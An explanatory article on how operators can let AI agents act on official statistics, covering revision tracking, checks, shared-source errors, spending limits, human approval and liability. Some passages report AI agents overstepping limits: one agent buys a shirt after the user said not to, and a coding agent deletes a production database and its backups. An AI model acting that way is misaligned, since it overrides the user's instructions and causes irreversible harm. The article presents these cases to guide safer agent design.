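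Checking data against a second publisher can expose errors that the first one missed, provided that the second has its own data and measures the same thing. Even the two BLS employment surveys can appear to conflict. In July 2025, the payroll survey showed 73,000 more jobs, while the household survey showed 260,000 fewer people in work. The household survey also counts groups such as the self-employed, and a change in it must reach about 600,000 to be statistically significant. Neither change was significant, so the surveys don't contradict each other.

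### Finding and correcting past answers

An answer can become outdated after the user has read it. To find such answers, the operator needs a record of every figure behind each one:

```
answer:    1042
series:    US payroll jobs, seasonally adjusted
period:    2025-06
value:     +147,000
vintage:   2025-07-03
flag:      preliminary
```

The operator also has to learn about corrections. FRED's API can list recently updated series and the dates of a series' revisions, according to HexDocs' *Fred.Series*. For payroll figures, the operator can schedule a check after each monthly release and after the benchmark revision. For research papers and laws, Gracia points to public lists of retractions and corrections that programs can read. When a figure changes, a program can handle most of the recall:

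1. It finds every saved answer that used the old value, including answers that used it in a calculation.
2. It repeats each calculation with the new value.
3. It checks whether the answer's statements are still true.
4. It sends a correction to the people who received an answer that no longer holds, or asks a person to review it first.

The August 2025 revision would have affected three answers from July in different ways:

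| Answer given in July | New value | Action |
|---|---|---|
| "Employers added 147,000 jobs in June." | 14,000 | Correct it |
| "Job growth averaged 145,500 a month in May and June." | 16,500 | Correct it |
| "The US had more than 159 million payroll jobs in June." | 159,466,000 | None, because it is still true |

A search for "147,000" would miss the second answer, so the operator has to save the inputs to every calculation. Checking a written conclusion such as "the labour market is healthy" takes judgement, and a person should review it if somebody may have acted on it.

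A correction should also explain why the answer changed. If BLS has revised its estimate, the original answer matched the official figure when the agent gave it. If the agent used the wrong series, the answer was never right, and the operator should look for other answers with the same mistake. Users will learn to ignore correction notices if they get one for every small revision, so the operator needs a threshold, such as a change that reverses the answer's conclusion. Users who need exact figures, such as people who update a financial model every month, can ask to receive every revision.

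## Deciding when an agent may act on the data

A reader may notice if an agent reports a wrong unemployment rate, but if the agent pays, orders, allocates or publishes because of that rate, the mistake takes effect before anyone sees the figure. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI*, point out that human analysts are skeptical of incomplete or wrong data, whereas agents "act on whatever they're handed".

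Ang, Huang and colleagues give the example of a company's taxes in *Agentic Data Environments*. An agent that only estimates last quarter's revenue doesn't change the accounts. An agent that also reconciles the accounts and files the tax return changes the company's records and submits a legal document, so a mistake can lead to a penalty. The benefits of automation build up slowly over many successes, but a single failure can be sudden, expensive and hard to reverse.

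### When another check is worth its cost

Suppose a charity's agent pays a $2,000 grant to every county with an unemployment rate above 8%. Because the agent sometimes uses a wrong rate, 2% of its payments go to counties that don't qualify, and the charity counts each of these grants as a total loss. The expected loss per payment is 2% of $2,000, or $40.

For $5, an employee can look up the rate on the statistical office's website before the agent pays. The check is worthwhile if it prevents more than $5 of expected loss:

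error rate × loss × share of errors caught > cost of the check

0.02 × $2,000 × share caught > $5, so share caught > 1/8

The check is worth making if it catches more than one error in eight, counting only errors that would change the decision. Misreading a rate of 12% as 11%, for example, doesn't count because it leads to the same payment.

False alarms increase the share of errors the check must catch to justify its cost. If the check also holds up 5% of correct payments, and each takes $20 of staff time to sort out, that adds about $1 per payment. The check then has to catch 15% of errors instead of 12.5%.

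Each additional check has less loss left to prevent. If the employee catches half the errors, the expected loss falls to $20, so another $5 check must catch at least a quarter of the remaining errors to cover its cost. A second employee who looks at the same web page probably won't catch that many.

The error rate has to cover the whole task. Mendoza and colleagues warn that small errors can cascade when an agent chains several tool calls. If each of a task's five steps has an independent 2% chance of an error that spoils the result, the task fails 9.6% of the time and the expected loss rises to $192.

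The operator must also allow for uncertainty about the error rate. An agent that answers all 300 questions in a test correctly could still have an error rate of 1%. On a $2,000 grant, that is an expected loss of up to $20, but on a $200,000 grant it is up to $2,000, which would pay for a thorough review.

The rule works with averages, so it suits losses the charity can absorb. A charity with $200,000 in the bank can survive a few wrong $2,000 grants, but one wrong $200,000 grant would close it. To prevent a loss of that size, the operator should limit what the agent can spend, however low the error rate.

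### What a second source adds

The agent could instead compare two sources and pay only if both show the county above 8%. If each source is wrong 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004).

Two servers often get their data from the same publisher. Suppose each source is wrong 2% of the time, and four fifths of those errors come from a shared publisher. Then both sources are wrong together at least 1.6% of the time. Separate errors that happen to coincide add only about 0.002 percentage points.

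| | Independent errors | Four fifths of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources wrong | 0.04% | About 1.6% |
| Expected loss that remains per payment | $0.80 | About $32 |
| Most that the second source is worth per payment | $39.20 | About $8 |

If each comparison costs $5, the second source is barely worth using in the shared case. If 95% of errors were shared, each comparison would be worth about $2, less than it costs. An operator should therefore count sources by publisher rather than by server.

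The agent itself can also cause shared errors. If it confuses the year of a release with the year of the data, it will probably make the same mistake at both sources. An ordinary program that requests the second value with fixed codes avoids this.

### Many agents, one source

Suppose 1,000 charities run the same kind of agent, and each pays one grant a month. If their errors are independent, about 20 grants go wrong each month, and rarely more than 33, at a typical cost of $40,000. If all the errors come from one shared dataset, no grants go wrong in most months, but about once every four years all 1,000 go wrong together, at a cost of $2 million.

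In both cases, the average loss is $40,000 a month and each charity sees a 2% error rate in its own records, so no charity can tell from its own test that it would fail at the same time as the others.

Each loss can also be larger when many agents act at once. If 1,000 agents sell the same stock because of the same false figure, the price falls, and the lower price may prompt other programs to sell. An operator that considers only its own $2,000 will spend too little on checks, because other people bear part of the damage.

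### The false tweet of April 2013

On 23 April 2013, someone took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. US share indexes lost about 1% within minutes. KQED (2013) cites a Reuters estimate that the drop wiped $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500. The Associated Press and the White House quickly denied the report, and prices recovered just as fast. The $136.5 billion was therefore a brief fall in market value, and nobody seems to know how much the people who sold at the bottom lost.

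Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex concluded that people probably made the first trades after the tweet and that trading programs joined in once prices were falling. The usual explanation is instead that computers read the tweet and sold. Trading programs could read tweets by then, but Fortune (2013) reports that the first high-speed traders reacted only after 15 seconds, whereas most such programs respond within milliseconds. By Hunsader's count, 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds.

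The false tweet that Obama was injured was easy to check independently. According to the South China Morning Post's *False tweet that Obama was injured raises social media doubts*, a trader on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange phoned a client two blocks from the White House.

### The Compound liquidations of November 2020

Compound is a lending service that runs as a set of programs on a blockchain. Borrowers put up cryptocurrency as collateral. If a loan becomes too large for its collateral, anyone can liquidate it by repaying part of the debt and taking collateral at a discount. Most liquidators use bots that watch for such loans.

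On 26 November 2020, the price of DAI, a cryptocurrency meant to stay at $1, briefly rose by 30% on the exchange Coinbase Pro. The lending protocol Compound took its prices from that exchange, so it counted a debt of 1,000 DAI as $1,300. Liquidators took $88.4 million of collateral from 124 users, according to The Block's *DAI price increase led to a massive $88 million worth of liquidations* (2020).

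The borrowers lost much less than $88.4 million, because liquidation also cancelled part of their debts. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) puts the liquidators' profit at $8.38 million. That figure uses Compound's prices, so liquidators who bought DAI for less elsewhere would have earned more.

Conference slides from BIS (the Bank for International Settlements) state that the price moved only on the exchanges Coinbase and Uniswap, and leave open whether somebody manipulated it. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, acknowledged that some users thought the service had worked flawlessly, while others blamed its reliance on one exchange. Both views are reasonable, because the programs followed their rules, but those rules allowed one exchange's price to trigger sales that borrowers couldn't reverse.

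### Automated systems and agents in 2026

The closest recent parallel happened on 10 March 2026 at Aave, another lending service. Aave accepts as collateral a token called wstETH, which is worth about 1.23 times as much as the cryptocurrency ether. Aave caps the token's price to stop anyone from inflating it. A program calculates the cap from a reference ratio and its date, then adds an allowance for growth.

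A new automated "Risk Agent" tried to update both numbers. (It was a program that set prices, and none of the accounts describes it as a language model.) Chaos Labs, which ran it, explains the failure in *Post-Mortem*:

1. The agent calculated that the ratio should rise from 1.1572 to 1.2282, its value seven days earlier.
2. A safety limit allowed the ratio to rise by only 3% every three days, so it stopped at 1.1919.
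3. The date had no such limit and moved to seven days earlier as planned.
4. Aave added seven days' growth to a ratio that was too low and got a cap of 1.1939, about 2.85% below the rate it had been using.
5. Loans that had enough collateral now appeared to have too little, and liquidators took about $26 million of it from 34 accounts.

The liquidators gained about 499 ether, mostly by buying the collateral below its market price. Aave recovered about 155 ether and planned to compensate users for the rest from its treasury.

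LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, by an independent reviewer that Aave partly funds, points out that a simulation would have caught the error. Even checking whether the new cap was above the current market rate would have been enough. Rekt's *Aave*, an anonymous account, reports that the update took effect one block later (about 12 seconds) without human review, and that Aave's wider system had sent more than 1,200 updates without an incident. But this was the new agent's first update, so that record was weak evidence that the agent would work.

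Official data can also be wrong at the sensor, and a digital signature does not expose this kind of error. In April 2026, temperatures at Météo-France's station at Charles de Gaulle airport jumped by 4°C and 5°C on two evenings, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The betting site Polymarket uses these readings to settle bets on Paris temperatures. Euronews (2026) reports that other sources showed different temperatures on the first evening and that one user made almost €30,000. Météo-France suspects tampering and filed a complaint.

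OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) describes faulty price code that Claude Opus 4.6 helped to write. According to Rekt, the lending service Moonwell then valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. The model did not make the decisions that followed from the false price.

No public case appears to show a language-model agent losing money because it acted on a wrong official statistic. The older cases are useful evidence about relying on a single source and about many programs reacting at once, but they are less useful for estimating losses. Trading and liquidation programs act within seconds, while most agents that use monthly statistics have time to check them. A language model might also notice that a 30% rise is odd for a currency meant to stay at $1, which Compound's programs couldn't do. However, share prices rebounded within minutes in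 2013, while grant money that a county has already spent can't be recovered.

The two settings become alike when a major statistic comes out. In 2013, Fortune cited the monthly US jobs report as an example of news that most trading programs responded to. Agents that wait for the same release will also act at the same time.

### Permission by type of action

An operator can start by deciding which actions the agent may take alone:

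| Action | If the figure is wrong | Reasonable permission |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a report | An editor can correct it | The agent may act alone |
| Publish a figure | The operator can correct the page but not every copy | Automatic checks and a delay |
| Place an order that can be cancelled | The operator can cancel it before the deadline | A spending limit and an alert to staff |
| Pay a grant | The money may be gone | A person approves it, unless the amount is small |

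An agent's permission to act should cover one task. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt but not buy it. The agent orders the shirt anyway, and the shop accepts the order because the user approved general access weeks earlier. The agent's provider never passes on the instruction not to buy. Luitel proposes that the provider sign a record of the task's limits and that the shop check it before taking payment. A charity could similarly ask its bank to reject any grant that is above $2,000 or goes to an account that isn't on a list.

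Text that the agent retrieves should not change these limits. A footnote about a county's exceptional need may be a reason to ask a person, but it must not raise the maximum grant.

LlamaRisk recommends asking what would happen if an agent made the most extreme change its limits allow. A safety limit helped cause the Aave failure by cutting back one number and letting the other through. A program that enforces limits should reject the whole action if any part exceeds them.

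### Abstention and delay

An agent that can act also needs to know when to stop. Because access to a data server can make a model less willing to refuse, as in the GSA pilot, the operator should use an ordinary program to block the charity's payment if:

- the value is missing, out of date or for the wrong month
- it has changed by more than the operator considers plausible
- two sources disagree about whether the county qualifies
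- it is so close to 8% that sampling error or a normal revision could change the decision.

Blocking a payment can also do harm, because a county that qualifies has to wait for its money. The operator can decide in advance who reviews blocked payments and how quickly. It should also check a sample of the counties the agent turned down, because nobody can find a wrongly refused grant by checking the payments that were made.

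A delay gives the publisher and other users time to find an error. Even a few minutes would have been enough to catch the false tweet. A two-day delay won't catch a revision that arrives a month later, but it lets the charity pay ten counties first and look for problems before it pays the rest. If many operators use the same data, they can also act at different times, so that those who act later can learn from an early failure.

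Liquidations show how waiting can lead to losses. On the lending service MakerDAO, liquidators bid in auctions that lasted about two hours on average, whereas Compound's bots could finish in one transaction. The slower process left more time to notice a false price. But when ether fell by 43% in March 2020, the network became congested, the usual bots failed, and other bidders won collateral for almost nothing. A delay is safest when waiting does little harm, as with most grants.

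### Reversible steps and human approval

In April 2026, an AI coding agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the production database and all backups of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The hosting company's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API that the agent used deleted the data immediately. ITPro reports that the hosting company has since added the 48-hour period to its API.

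An operator should look for such differences before giving an agent access. Ang and colleagues also recommend letting agents try changes in a separate copy of the data, so that a person or program can inspect the result before it becomes permanent. For the grants, the agent can schedule payments that staff can cancel until the next morning. Once the money leaves the charity's account, the charity depends on somebody else to get it back. Aave, for example, recovered less than a third of what the liquidators had gained.

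Human approval helps only if the person has independent evidence. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, March 2026) cited a Financial Times report of four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week. Amazon replied that only one incident involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. It said the cause was unrelated to AI, and blamed user error and its own systems, which had let the mistake spread. The engineer was in a position to reject the advice, but apparently didn't notice that the source was out of date.

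Futurism reports that an engineer at Meta caused unauthorised access to data by acting on an agent's answer, and that Meta classified the incident at its second-highest level of severity. Meta said that the agent had only answered a question and that no user data was mishandled.

The person who approves a grant should see the publisher's own figure, its date and the 8% rule beside the agent's request, because a summary by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake. An operator can test approvers by occasionally adding a payment with a known error and stopping it before any money moves. If approvers catch only one error in ten, a $5 approval costs more than it saves on a $2,000 grant, and they may need more time, better evidence or fewer requests.

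### When the server is down

Agents need a fallback because public servers come with few guarantees. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Terms of Service* for its API, last revised in February 2024, do not guarantee that the service will be free of errors or interruptions. The U.S. Treasury's Fiscal Service may stop providing its API or data for any reason, according to its *Terms and Conditions for Web APIs (Application Programming Interfaces)*.

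For most payments, the safest fallback is to wait and alert a person. If waiting would do harm, the agent can use the last saved value, provided it hasn't expired and the payment is small. It can also use a second source if the operator has already checked that it uses the same definition and method. It should never use a figure from the model's memory. The program must also distinguish a missing value from zero, or it will reject every county whose rate it can't retrieve.

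A fallback can also create a new shared source of error. If 1,000 agents switch to the same backup when the main server fails, a mistake in the backup affects all of them.

### A log that explains the decision

When a payment goes wrong, the charity needs to know whether the data, the agent, the rule or the approver was at fault. The log should therefore cover the action as well as the figure. This is an invented example:

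```
task:      county grants, November 2026
limits:    $2,000 per county, listed accounts only
data:      County A, 8.4%, October 2026, preliminary
source:    statistical office, retrieved 2 December, 09:14
check:     second server also 8.4%, same publisher
rule:      version 3, pay if the rate is above 8.0%
decision:  pay $2,000
approval:  staff member 12, 2 December, 10:02
outcome:   scheduled, staff can cancel until 3 December, 08:00
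```

The log's line about the second server prevents an auditor from counting that server's 8.4% as independent evidence. The log includes the rule's version because someone may have changed the rule since. LlamaRisk could see the updates that reached Aave but couldn't inspect the code that produced them. The log should also include the model's version and every payment the agent blocked.

Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a decision from anything else that influenced it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause a payment without justifying it. A log that keeps only the official 8.4% would make the payment look sound even if the agent had chosen the county because of the note. The operator should therefore save everything the agent read and did during the task, and protect the record against later changes.

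To resolve disputes, companies need to be able to match their records. The agent's provider, the shop and the payment service may each have an accurate record but use different identifiers. Luitel suggests giving each task a temporary reference number that all three store. This number can also reveal a user's activity across companies, so only the companies involved in the task should see it.

### Who pays for a loss

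Under the terms of the public services, the operator usually bears the loss. The Census Bureau provides its API "as is" and excludes liability for consequential damages, such as the loss from a grant that goes to the wrong county. Users also agree to cover claims and legal costs that arise from their use of the API. If somebody sued the bureau over the charity's grant, the bureau could ask the charity to pay. The Fiscal Service's terms also put the risk on the user.

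Private hosts use similar language. Google's *Disclaimer* for public data in its search engine says errors may come from the data provider or from Google, and rejects liability for actions people take because of the data. The disclaimer doesn't cover Data Commons.

These terms don't rule out every claim. A county that wrongly missed a grant never agreed to them and might have a claim against the charity. Courts may also refuse to enforce a disclaimer, for instance after deliberate wrongdoing. Suing a US agency is harder, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims arising from misrepresentation.

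It is less clear how an operator and the companies behind its agent should divide a loss. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates records of what a user approved and what each participant saw, but Luitel notes that AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the records.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, would fill part of the gap. It would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, and would direct the standards agency NIST to identify or develop ways to verify an agent's authority. But it wouldn't expressly require records that connect the different companies in a transaction. NIST's draft plan from February 2026 starts with agents inside organisations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

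Aave promised to compensate users, so they didn't have to prove who was at fault. But the promise didn't settle who should pay in the end. Rekt reports that one delegate in Aave's governance wanted the contractor, Chaos Labs, to repay the treasury, since otherwise the company would have little reason to prevent the next mistake.

An operator can settle some of this in advance through its contracts with the companies that supply the agent and make the payments. The contracts can state who pays for a wrong action, who must keep which records and how quickly each side must report an error. Where a supplier won't accept any liability, the operator should assume it will cover the loss itself and limit the agent's total daily spending accordingly.
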